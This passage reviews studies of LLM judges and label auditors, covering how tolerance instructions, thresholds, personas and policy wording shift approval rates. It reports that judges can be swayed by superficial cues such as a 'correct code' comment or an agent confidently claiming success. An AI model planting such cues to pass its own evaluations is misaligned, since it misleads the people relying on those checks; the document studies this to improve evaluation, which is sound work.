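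None of the experiments described here ran the same audit on a model before and after this stage of its training, which would test the explanation directly. GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were strict judges, even though they are also chat models and presumably went through similar training. If such training makes auditors lenient, its effect must depend heavily on the model and the task.

### Plausible wording

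The evidence that wording matters is much better. Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code" to the top of each program, which did not change how the program worked. The table shows the effect on Python programs.

| Judge | Correct programs approved, no comment | Correct programs approved, with comment | Wrong programs rejected, no comment | Wrong programs rejected, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
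| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 63.1% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 63.5% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 58.1% |

Every judge approved more programs of both kinds, so the comment lowered the threshold for approval, much as written explanations did for answers about images. Other superficial changes made approval less likely. GPT-4o's approval of correct Python programs fell by 24.2 points when a comment misdescribed the task. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 such influences, including length, appeals to authority and an assertive tone, and found that even strong models were susceptible to several.

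Wording can't fully explain the approvals, because GPT-4o approved 36.9% of the wrong Python programs even without the comment. Some judges also approve answers that aren't plausible at all. Thakur and colleagues answered every quiz question with only "Yes" or "Sure", and Llama 2 70B marked a significant number of these answers correct.

Sun and colleagues also blame wording for the leniency they found, arguing that judges believe an agent that confidently reports success. Removing the agent's notes and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the screenshots affected only 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the judge with some randomness. The verdicts clearly depend on the text, but removing it also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, so the text helped the judges more often than it misled them. Testing the explanation would require removing only the claim of success and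 counting how many more failures the judges then caught.

### Errors that are hard to find

An auditor may approve a wrong label because it doesn't notice the error. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested what makes errors hard for a model to detect. Wrong answers from stronger models were harder to identify than those from weaker ones. The verifier models recognised more of the correct answers on easier problems, but problem difficulty had no predictable effect on how many wrong answers they rejected.

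In a label audit, a better annotator can therefore lower the auditor's true rejection rate, because it makes fewer errors but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. A rate measured on an old annotator's labels may be too high for its replacement.

Partly correct answers are especially hard to catch. In the quiz study, Thakur and colleagues gave the judges the correct answers, yet GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 33.9% of incomplete answers, such as "Edward" for the Tudor king Edward VI, compared with 98.3% of answers that named a wrong person or thing. Labelling the double-charge message a billing problem is a similar error, and an auditor looking for a clear contradiction won't find one.

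Lack of effort doesn't seem to fully explain missed errors, because making an auditor work harder doesn't reliably make it more accurate. When Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging each Python program, it rejected 69.7% of the wrong programs, up from 63.5%, but approved only 63.8% of the correct ones, down from 79.7%. Its average accuracy fell from 71.6% to about 66.8%, so the extra step made it stricter but no better at telling correct programs from wrong ones. In the computer-use study, more reasoning improved the weakest judges by a few points and the best ones by almost nothing.

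### Missing reference answers

Without a correct answer to compare against, an auditor has to rely on its own judgement. GPT-4o was strict on the fire-safety questions, where it had the official answers. This is consistent with the idea that a reference answer prevents leniency, but the study didn't test GPT-4o without those answers.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) offers another hint. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 could see the retrieved documents, and it gave an average of 1.667 for whether they supported the answers, while the human raters gave 1.632. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave 1.442 and the human raters gave 1.240. GPT-5.4 was more generous relative to the human raters on correctness, which the documents could not fully settle, but correctness may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

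*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared 11 judges with and without reference answers. References raised average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. This suggests that judges rely less on their own differing standards when they have a reference. It doesn't show that they reject more wrong answers, since judges can also agree to approve a wrong answer.

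Judges don't always follow the reference, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. Reliability dropped sharply because the judges fell back on what they already knew. The same tendency could cause errors in auditing, since a company's labelling rules can conflict with a model's ordinary understanding of a word. An auditor might call the double-charge message a billing problem even after reading a rule that assigns it to account closure.

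Missing reference answers can't fully explain leniency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strict on Python programs even though it had no reference solution, and GPT-4 Turbo passed most of the incomplete quiz answers even though it was given the correct ones. A label audit also can't supply a reference answer for every item, because a company that already had the correct label for each message would not need the audit.

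## What a tolerance instruction changes

Many researchers tell their auditor to be lenient. An instruction such as "approve any defensible label" can stop an auditor from rejecting good labels over trivial objections, but it also raises the approval rate without improving the labels. The auditor may accept weaker evidence that a label is right, in which case it will approve more wrong labels. Or it may judge only whether the label is reasonable, which is an easier test to pass. It may then make no mistakes, but readers may still take its approval rate for the share of labels that are right.

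### Common wordings

| Instruction | What it lets through | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any defensible label | Labels that someone could argue for | Who has to find the argument convincing |
| Ignore minor errors | Labels that are slightly off | Which errors are minor |
| Give partial credit | Labels that are partly right | How much has to be right |
| Give the benefit of the doubt | Labels the auditor is unsure about | How much doubt is too much |
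| Reject only clear errors | Everything except obvious mistakes | To whom the mistake must be clear |

None of these phrases sets a definite standard. An error that is obvious to a strong model may not be obvious to a weak one, so "reject only clear errors" probably makes weak auditors more lenient than strong ones.

The clinical audit in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* used a version of that last instruction. It told Gemini 2.5 Pro to flag a label only if the model could explain a clinically meaningful inconsistency, and it counted a label as a likely error only if at least four of five runs flagged it. The voting rule also makes the audit more tolerant, because if each run independently has a 60% chance of flagging a particular error, four or more runs will flag it only 34% of the time. The audit still flagged 279 of the 1,047 labels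 (26.6%), so a tolerant prompt doesn't guarantee a high approval rate when the labels are bad.

In *StepSafe* (2026), GPT-5.6 labels the steps at which an AI agent's actions become harmful, and a second model accepts, revises or rejects each label. The researchers set aside any step without a "defensible" label. But they also give the second model a list of errors to look for, such as inferring permission just because a tool is available, or treating a proposed action as one the agent has already taken. This list makes it harder to count a known mistake as defensible.

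Giving partial credit can make grading better or worse, depending on the task. *SLMJury* includes a lenient prompt, which tells the judge to give partial credit and overlook minor errors, among six "adversarial" prompts meant to mislead judges. That makes sense because its judges decide whether a final answer is correct, and a wrong choice on a multiple-choice test gets no credit for being close. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), a liberal partial-credit prompt brought every tested model's marks closer to the human marks on average. Human examiners also give partial credit, so the stricter prompt didn't match how they grade.

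### Three prompts for one message

Take the earlier message "You charged me twice, so please close my account," for which the right label is account closure. Suppose the auditor receives the company's rules and one of these instructions:

- Strict: "Approve the label only if it clearly fits and no other category could apply. If in doubt, reject it."
- Neutral: "Approve the label if it is the right one under the rules. Otherwise reject it."
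- Tolerant: "Approve the label if a reasonable person could defend it. Reject it only if it is clearly wrong."

An auditor that followed the wording would give these verdicts:

| Instruction | Label: billing problem | Label: account closure |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Reject | Reject |
| Neutral | Reject | Approve |
| Tolerant | Approve | Approve |

Under the strict instruction, the auditing model rejects even the right label, because the message mentions a charge and someone could file it under billing. Under the tolerant instruction, it approves the billing label for the same reason. If a dataset contained 100 messages like this one, half with each label, the approval rate would be 0%, 50% or 100% depending on the prompt.

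In the tolerant prompt, "Reject it only if it is clearly wrong" lowers the threshold for accepting a label, and "a reasonable person could defend it" changes the question from whether the label is right to whether it is defensible. The strict prompt also changes the question, to whether the label is the only possible one.

### Lowering the threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is noisy. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to human labellers who decide whether online posts break a platform's rules. Each post gives the labeller a weaker or stronger impression that it breaks the rules, and the labeller reports a violation if that impression exceeds a threshold. Mistakes happen because some harmless posts give a stronger impression than some harmful ones.

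An auditor fits the same description. Each label has some amount of support, as the auditor sees it, and the auditor approves the label if the support exceeds its threshold. Suppose support for wrong labels follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0, support for correct labels follows one with mean 1.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Write t for the threshold and Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then:

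share of correct labels approved = 1 − Φ(t − 1.5)

share of wrong labels approved = 1 − Φ(t)

The last two columns of the table assume that 90% of the labels are correct.

| Threshold | Correct labels approved | Wrong labels approved | Approval rate | Share of approved labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 40% | 4% | 37% | 98.9% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 72% | 96.8% |
| −0.25 | 96% | 60% | 92% | 93.5% |

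Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to −0.25 raises the approval rate by 20 points. In a set of 1,000 labels, the auditor approves about 168 more correct labels and 37 more wrong ones. The labels haven't changed, and the auditor is no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Its discrimination (d′ in signal detection theory) is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which is 1.5 in every row.

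Researchers can calculate d′ from an auditor's two rates. They convert each rate into the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share below it, then subtract. At the lower threshold, 96% becomes 1.75 and 60% becomes 0.25, a difference of 1.5. At the higher threshold, the points are 0.75 and −0.75, so the difference is again 1.5.

Raw agreement with reference labels can make the tolerant auditor look much better. In this example, agreement rises from 77% to 90% because most labels are correct and the auditor now approves most of them. Raw agreement peaks at 91% with a threshold of about −0.72, but at that threshold the auditor approves 76% of the wrong labels. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that assesses damaged buildings. If a test set contains many dangerous buildings, a model that calls buildings dangerous more readily can score higher on accuracy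 even if it is no better, or is worse, at telling dangerous buildings from safe ones.

The auditor in the running example, which approves 96% of correct labels and 75% of wrong ones, has a d′ of about 1.1. Its threshold is about 1.2 standard deviations below the midpoint between the two means. If a stricter prompt moved the threshold to the midpoint and changed nothing else, the auditor would catch about 70 of the 100 wrong support-message labels, up from 25, but it would also reject about 266 of the 900 correct ones, up from 36. Changing the strictness of an auditor with poor discrimination can't make it a good one. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes the converse point that two models can discriminate equally well and still have very different thresholds, so they need different remedies.

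Real judges can shift in roughly this way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant appeared to have checked its own work, but kept the recommendation and the reviews the same. With the most elaborate account of checking, the models wrongly rejected 60% of the correct recommendations, up from 39% with no account. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, so the models had become more inclined to reject recommendations, not less able to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. However, d′ is hard to estimate precisely here because the models caught nearly all the planted errors throughout (at least 99%). The effect also varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next 80B went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations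 to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models barely changed.

Chen and colleagues kept the instruction the same, and their models became stricter. Explanations, by contrast, made most of the judges of image questions more lenient. The experiment supports the model's central idea that a judge's threshold can move while its discrimination stays about the same. It doesn't show that a tolerance instruction always has this effect.

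A threshold change can also affect some categories much more than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used judges that gave each short factual answer a probability of being correct, which allowed a numerical threshold. When they raised one judge's threshold to 0.98, so that it accepted only 35% of a model's answers, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer it had rated 0.96. With thresholds set similarly, four judges accepted 54% to 92% of the right answers about the capitals of present-day states but only 13% to 45% of those about former states. A tolerance instruction could be just as uneven in the other direction, adding most of its approvals in the few categories where the auditor is least sure.

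The two-distribution model doesn't capture this because it treats all correct labels alike. It also leaves out labels that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. *Fairness On The Ground* warns that signal detection theory gives misleading estimates of the threshold when the evidence forms three clusters instead of two. Labels could easily form three clusters if many are defensible but not the best choice.

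### Changing the question

Suppose 900 of 1,000 labels are right, 60 are wrong but defensible, and 40 are indefensible. An auditor that always identified the right label would approve 900 if asked whether each label was right. Telling it to give the benefit of the doubt would make no difference, because there would be no uncertain cases. But if asked whether each label was defensible, it would approve 960. Both 90% and 96% would be accurate answers to the questions asked, but only 90% would be the share of labels that are right.

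The reference labels therefore have to change with the question. The 60 extra approvals count as false approvals if the reference lists one right label per item, but as correct if it lists every defensible label. A company that estimates its auditor's true approval and rejection rates for one question can't use them to correct an approval rate from the other.

Some prompts replace the judge's original question with a much easier one. LoCoMo tests how well AI systems remember long conversations, and a judge compares each answer with an official one. The judge prompt in *Cognis* (2026) tells the judge to be "generous" and to count an answer as correct if it "touches on the same topic" as the official answer. The prompt's example is a question about what someone got on a trip to Hawaii, and the official answer is "a shell necklace". A judge that took the instruction literally would also accept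 "a wooden bracelet", because both answers are about souvenirs from Hawaii.

*Cognis* adapted this prompt from the evaluation of an earlier memory system, Mem0, and *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) credits the same source. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) still used nearly identical wording in October 2026. The prompt's instruction to treat "May 7th" and "7 May" as the same date is reasonable, because only the format differs, but the rule about topics can lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) gave the judge deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, and it accepted 62.8% of them.

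It can be hard to tell whether a tolerance instruction has lowered a real auditor's threshold or changed the question it answers. One clue is which label the auditor would choose itself. If it chooses account closure as the best label but still approves "billing problem", it is judging whether the label is acceptable. If it doesn't clearly favor either label and approves, the instruction is more likely to have lowered the threshold.

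### Items with several acceptable labels

The best argument for tolerance is that some items have more than one acceptable label. An auditor that accepts only a single answer will reject good labels on those items.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study rating indeterminacy, where one rater can consider several ratings of an item correct. This happens when the item lacks context or the definition of a category is incomplete. In ordinary disagreement, by contrast, each rater has one answer in mind and the answers conflict. To capture indeterminacy, Guerdan and colleagues ask raters for a "response set" containing every rating that could reasonably apply. On a yes-or-no question, the possible sets are {yes}, {no} and {yes, no}. The usual method, forced choice, requires each rater to pick a single rating.

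Take the message "My parcel never came and I want my money back." The company's rule is to label messages by what the customer wants, but nothing in the definitions settles whether a refund for a lost parcel is a billing problem or a delivery problem. Suppose ten people list every label they would accept:

| Labels the person would accept | People |
|---|---|
| Delivery problem only | 4 |
| Billing problem only | 1 |
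| Either | 5 |

Of ten people, nine would accept "delivery problem" and six would accept "billing problem", so five would accept either. If each person had to pick one label, delivery would win by nine votes to one if those five all picked it, and billing would win by six to four if they all picked billing. A reference built from forced choices could therefore mark either label wrong, though most of the ten people would accept each one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices generally aren't enough to determine how many people would have accepted each label, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels fit.

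The choice of method can also affect which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In their main example, on toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the models were measured against response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

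Guerdan and colleagues calculated the human response sets in this comparison from the forced choices rather than collecting them from people. To do so, they used a range of assumptions about how often someone who picked one answer would also have accepted another. The 30% figure depends on those assumptions, and the models are old. The evidence that models differ is more direct, since the researchers asked each model for both kinds of answer. On a fluency test, when a model had picked the negative answer, the estimated chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. Two auditors with the same view of an item can therefore give different verdicts because they choose differently when more than one answer seems acceptable.

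A tolerant prompt may also change verdicts on clear items. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), changing a safety policy from strict to lenient flipped 30% to 68% of verdicts on clear items and 34% to 78% on ambiguous ones.

### When a tolerant approval rate is useful

A tolerant approval rate is useful if any acceptable label would serve the purpose. Suppose a company's billing and delivery teams can both refund a lost parcel. If the company wants to know how many messages will reach a team that can help, it makes sense to approve either label. But if it is counting delivery problems to decide whether to change couriers, the labels aren't interchangeable. An annotator that labels every lost-parcel message as billing would pass the tolerant audit and make the courier look better than it is.

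Besides a figure such as "93% approved", the company also needs to report what the auditor was allowed to accept. The report should give the full prompt, the auditor's exact model version, the date, and the same auditor's approval rate for the same labels under a neutral prompt. The gap between the two rates shows how much of the result depends on tolerance, but not how much of that tolerance is justified. To measure that, people have to list the acceptable labels for a sample of items, and the company has to check how often the auditor approves labels on those lists and rejects labels that are not on them. The company should also give the rates by category, since tolerance may affect a few categories far more than the rest.

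A high tolerant approval rate also means less when more labels are acceptable per item. With five categories and one right label per item, labels assigned at random would be right 20% of the time. If an average of 1.5 labels were acceptable, random labels would pass 30% of the time, and with an average of 2.5, they would pass half the time.

Describing the disputed labels can help readers as much as another percentage, because it lets them decide which labels to accept. Spangher and colleagues reported that one of the researchers behind the rulemaking benchmark DOCKET checked a sample of its model-written labels and agreed with 97 of the 102 they could decide on (95.1%). The paper also describes the other five. Two were cases on which reasonable readers could differ, and another was a comment about vaccines that the model had labeled "other" instead of health. Accepting the two debatable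 labels would raise the figure to 97.1%, and accepting all five as borderline would raise it to 100%. The checker saw the model's labels, though, so anchoring may have raised all three figures.

Another safeguard is to have the auditor quote the words that support the label. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* warns that a liberal grader may give credit for reasoning that isn't there, and recommends giving credit only when the model can identify the part of the student's answer that earns it. Requiring a quote should stop the auditor from inventing support, but it won't catch every partly right label. For the double-charge message, the auditor could quote "you charged me twice" and still approve the billing label.

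### Writing the boundary cases into the definitions

The company can decide which borderline labels are right instead of telling the auditor to tolerate them. It could add a rule such as "A refund request for a parcel that never arrived is a delivery problem." The annotator and the auditor would then apply the same standard, and the auditor could be strict about it. A tolerance instruction changes only the auditor's standard, so the annotator can still label similar messages differently.

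*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) argues that detailed rules suit models particularly well. People work best from short guidelines and can ask about difficult cases. A model can't ask the researcher what a category was meant to include, but it can use long instructions that cover many exceptions. In the paper's procedure, annotators label examples, discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines, then repeat. On six text-classification tasks, guidelines revised this way raised kappa between the models and human reference labels by 0.1 to 0.5, compared with guidelines written in one attempt.

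That is a large gain, but the experiments tested models that assign labels, not auditors that check them. Cheng and colleagues also point out that better agreement with human labels doesn't always mean a model is closer to the truth, because the human labels can be wrong. A rule about lost parcels can make everyone agree without being the best way to sort them, though a consistent rule is good enough for many uses.

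The annotator also needs any new rules. If the company revises its definitions after the data is labeled and gives the new version only to the auditor, the auditor will reject labels that were acceptable under the old one, and the approval rate will fall because the definitions changed.

No set of rules will cover every message. For messages the rules don't cover, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option to yes-or-no questions, for cases where both answers are reasonable. In a label audit, the third verdict could be "another label fits equally well". If the auditor approved 880 of 1,000 labels, rejected 50 and gave the third verdict to 70, the company could report both 88%, counting only the approved labels, and 95%, counting the doubtful ones as well. It could then read the 70 messages and write rules for the most common kinds.

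## How far wording moves verdicts in experiments

In experiments, changing a prompt's wording shifted verdicts by anywhere from almost nothing to about 70 points, depending on the model and on what the wording changed. The judges in these experiments assessed agents' behaviour and answers to questions, not labels, so the effects may differ in size in a label audit.

### Strict and lenient versions of one policy

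*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tests the effect of wording most directly. Each judge assessed the same 200 records of AI agents at work, taken from a collection called ASSEBench, and decided whether the agent had behaved safely under a strict policy and under a lenient one. A verdict of "safe" corresponds to approving a label.

Both policies cover the same six kinds of misconduct, such as helping with fraud or sharing a user's data without permission. The strict policy uses phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and tells the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy uses "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and tells the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

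| Judge | Verdicts that flipped, all records | Clear records | Ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |

Of the 516 flips, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the flip rate is almost exactly the rise in the share of records the judge labeled safe. Someone who used DeepSeek V3.2 to score an agent could raise the score by 70.5 points without changing the agent's behavior. On ATBench, another collection of agent records, the four smaller judges changed their verdicts on 25% to 71% of the records.

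People had labelled each of these records under both a strict rule and a lenient one. The researchers call a record clear if the two human labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. A judge that applied both policies as people applied their rules would flip on every ambiguous record and no clear ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 31% of the clear records and 34% of the ambiguous ones, so its flips were almost unrelated to whether the human labels differed.

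A flip on a clear record suggests an error, because one of the two verdicts must contradict the human label. The error is a false approval under the lenient policy if people called the record unsafe, or a false alarm under the strict policy if they called it safe. DeepSeek V3.2 flipped on 68% of the clear records, so its average error rate on them across the two policies was at least 34%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the minimum was about 16%.

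These minimums assume that the tested policies set the same thresholds as the human rules, which is doubtful. The researchers wrote the policies around their own six criteria, while the human labels follow ASSEBench's rules, and the paper doesn't show that the two match. If the tested strict policy is stricter than the human one, or the tested lenient policy is looser, a judge can apply both tested policies correctly and still change its verdict on a clear record.

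The rules on user data show how this could happen. Under the strict policy, sharing data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, it is unsafe only if clear evidence shows that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. If an agent sends a customer's address to a courier and the record doesn't mention permission, a careful human reader would call this unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the lenient one. The policies therefore differ in what a labeller must check, as well as in where they set the threshold.

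The researchers also wrote a second pair of policies based on ASSEBench's risk categories, which flipped between 45% and 60% of verdicts on 150 records. These policies are closer to the human labellers' rules in topic, though not necessarily in strictness. The flips on clear records are good evidence that the judges and the human labellers applied different standards, but they can't show how often a judge misread its policy.

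### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. The researchers ran each judge three times with an identical prompt at temperature 0 and counted how often two runs disagreed. They also reworded the policy by restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewording preserved the policy's meaning, including its scope, its exceptions and how serious an action had to be to count as unsafe.

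The table gives the rerun rate and the flips from rewording beyond that rate. The last column covers softening "must not" to "should avoid", which, unlike the other rewordings, changes the meaning slightly.

| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra flips, same meaning | Extra flips, softened wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | −2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
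| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Some kinds of rewording had larger effects than these averages. Moving the exceptions to the front flipped an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts. The researchers give this as the maximum, but their table lists 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when they restructured the sentences. These figures exclude the 153 of 735 rewording trials in which Gemini 3 Flash returned unreadable output.

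In one record, an agent republished copyrighted public-health material, and people had labelled this safe under both rules. DeepSeek V3.2 classified the record as safe in all three runs with the original policy, and again when the policy was in the passive voice. It classified it as unsafe after the researchers replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", and also after they moved the exceptions.

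The lenient policy changed far more verdicts than rewordings that kept the policy's meaning. With the rerun rate subtracted, it flipped about 66% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts, compared with 3.5% for the equivalent rewordings. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the judge most sensitive to rewording, the lenient policy had more than four times the effect. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. Equivalent rewording matters mainly when someone compares two approval rates that are only a few points apart.

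They also report that 18% to 43% of all flips in the rewording tests were "unreasonable", meaning that the record was clear and the new policy was equivalent to the old one. But this share includes flips that would have happened on a rerun. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is 31%, even though rewording flipped its verdicts no more often than running the same prompt again. Those flips are probably noise, and changing the wording wouldn't prevent them.

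The last column of the table is more useful for writing a tolerance instruction. Softening the verbs changed few verdicts, while the full lenient policy changed 32% to 71%. The full policy also included instructions for cases of doubt and required clearer evidence of greater harm, and those parts probably had most of the effect. The comparison is rough, because the softened version started from a standard policy instead of the strict one, and the two tests used different sets of records. The softening was also sometimes too slight, since annotators found that about 30% of the rewrites meant to change the meaning had not changed it.

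Reordering the policy or adding official-looking details also had small effects. Three of the four smaller judges shifted towards "safe" when the policy described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. Adding a version number and review notes to the policy flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of the smaller judges' verdicts, and 35 of the 43 flips were towards "unsafe", so an official-looking header may make a judge slightly stricter.

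A judge's sensitivity to rewording also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4 mini had the fewest extra flips of the four smaller judges under the original policy (1.1%) and the most under the second (6.1%). For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. A company therefore can't rely on a published ranking of judges by stability and has to test its own prompt.

Flip rates also changed when the researchers later repeated the switch from strict to lenient with the same four smaller models. The share of records on which the verdict flipped fell from 32.0% to 24.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 70.5% to 62.0% for DeepSeek V3.2, and rose by 2.5 and 3.5 points for the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely contradicts itself on a rerun, so chance is an unlikely explanation for its eight-point drop. The researchers note that providers may have updated the models between the two tests.

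### Lenient and strict personas

A prompt can also describe the judge's attitude without changing the grading rules. *SLMJury* (June 2026) calls such a description a persona. Five small models graded 64,824 answers to maths, science and general-knowledge questions under each persona, once giving a one-word verdict and once reasoning step by step first. The table shows how often their verdicts were right.

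| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One word | 86.8% | 76.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After reasoning | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | After reasoning | 87.6% | 86.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | One word | 87.6% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | One word | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4 | One word | 89.6% | 89.3% | 89.8% |

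The lenient persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.2 points when the model gave one-word verdicts, but the accuracy of the two best judges, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, changed by less than 0.3 points. The strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reasoned first. Qwen3 4B became more accurate under both personas when it gave one-word verdicts, so a persona's strictness alone doesn't determine its effect on accuracy.

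The researchers suggest that the lenient persona led Llama 3.1 8B to grade answers on whether the attempt was reasonable, and so to accept wrong ones, while the strict persona led Phi-4-mini to reject right ones. Both explanations are plausible, but accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error increased.

Steady accuracy doesn't prove that the verdicts stayed the same, either. Suppose a lenient persona made a judge approve 2,000 more answers, half of them correct. The 1,000 new errors would cancel the 1,000 corrections, leaving accuracy unchanged, but the approval rate would rise by three points. The results for Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 are therefore reassuring about accuracy but less informative about approval rates.

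These judges also saw the correct answer to each question, and the prompt for one-word verdicts told them to look only at the final answer. That leaves little room for leniency, because when the correct answer is 12, a judge only has to check whether the final answer is 12. A label auditor normally has no correct label to compare against, so a lenient persona could affect it more.

### Asking for certainty or raising the threshold

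Yue and Vance (November 2026) compared a stricter prompt with a stricter numerical threshold. Their judge, Qwen3.5 9B, assessed short factual answers from two other models without seeing the correct answers. It replied "yes" or "no", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "yes". Normally they accepted an answer if that probability was above 0.5.

To make the judge stricter, the researchers first told it to say "yes" only if the answer "is fully correct and you are certain of it". Separately, they kept the normal prompt and raised the threshold.

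| Prompt and threshold | Qwen2.5 7B's answers accepted | Llama 3.1 8B's answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt, 0.5 | 70% | 80% |
| Stricter prompt, 0.5 | 68% | 76% |
| Normal prompt, 0.974 for Qwen and 0.982 for Llama | 35% | 37% |

The stricter prompt lowered acceptance by only two to four points, and the share of correct answers that the judge rejected rose by about 1.5 points. Raising the threshold cut acceptance by about half.

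The judge's probabilities help explain the difference. At a threshold of 0.974, the judge rejects answers even when it assigns them odds of up to 37 to 1 of being right. To have the same effect, a prompt would have to lower those odds to even. Asking for certainty is unlikely to do that, because an answer with a probability of 0.97 may well meet the model's standard for certainty already.

The safety policies had a much larger effect, probably mainly because they changed the rules. Requiring a judge to be more certain doesn't change the capital of Kazakhstan, but the two safety policies define unsafe behaviour differently and give opposite instructions for doubtful cases. This would also explain why softening "must not" to "should avoid" had so little effect. Another possible reason is that the safety experiment compared a strict prompt with a lenient one, while Yue and Vance compared a strict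 prompt with a normal one, which is probably a smaller change.

The judges differed as well, and Yue and Vance tested the stricter wording on only one small model. They needed a strict judge because they were using its verdicts to train other models, so they had no reason to try a lenient prompt. Their result shows that asking a judge for more certainty can fail to make it much stricter, but leaves open whether asking for tolerance would also have little effect.

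Many tolerance instructions ask the judge to be generous, tell it to approve when in doubt, and widen the definition of an acceptable label. None of these experiments separates the effects of the three. A better test would have one judge check the same labels under three prompts, each containing only one of these instructions.

### Longer prompts and different models

A prompt can change a judge's leniency without mentioning leniency. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge 600 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. The judges also saw the correct answers. They tested each judge with three prompts (a minimal one, a short one with four examples, and a long one with detailed rules and 14 examples) at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60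 setups.

Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the prompt hardly affected it, but the kind of error changed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false approvals, not the share of wrong answers it approves. By this measure, leniency fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the long one.

That sounds like a large change, but the judges made few errors. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers. If accuracy was the same with both prompts, the errors divide roughly like this:

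| Prompt | False approvals | False rejections | Effect on the approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 17 | 4 | 2.2 points too high |
| Long | 11 | 10 | 0.2 points too high |

The long prompt therefore removed about six false approvals and added about six false rejections. Each change affected about 1% of the 600 answers, so together they lowered the approval rate by about two percentage points. The drop could be much larger for an auditor that made more errors, since the same shift from false approvals to false rejections would affect more verdicts.

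The judges may have become stricter because of the long prompt's rules rather than its length. Under those rules, a whole response is incorrect if it contains one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible, or if a part is missing. The judge must also check the reasoning. A long prompt with tolerant rules might make judges more lenient. Some of the extra false rejections may be correct applications of the new rules, for example when an answer reaches the right result through faulty reasoning.

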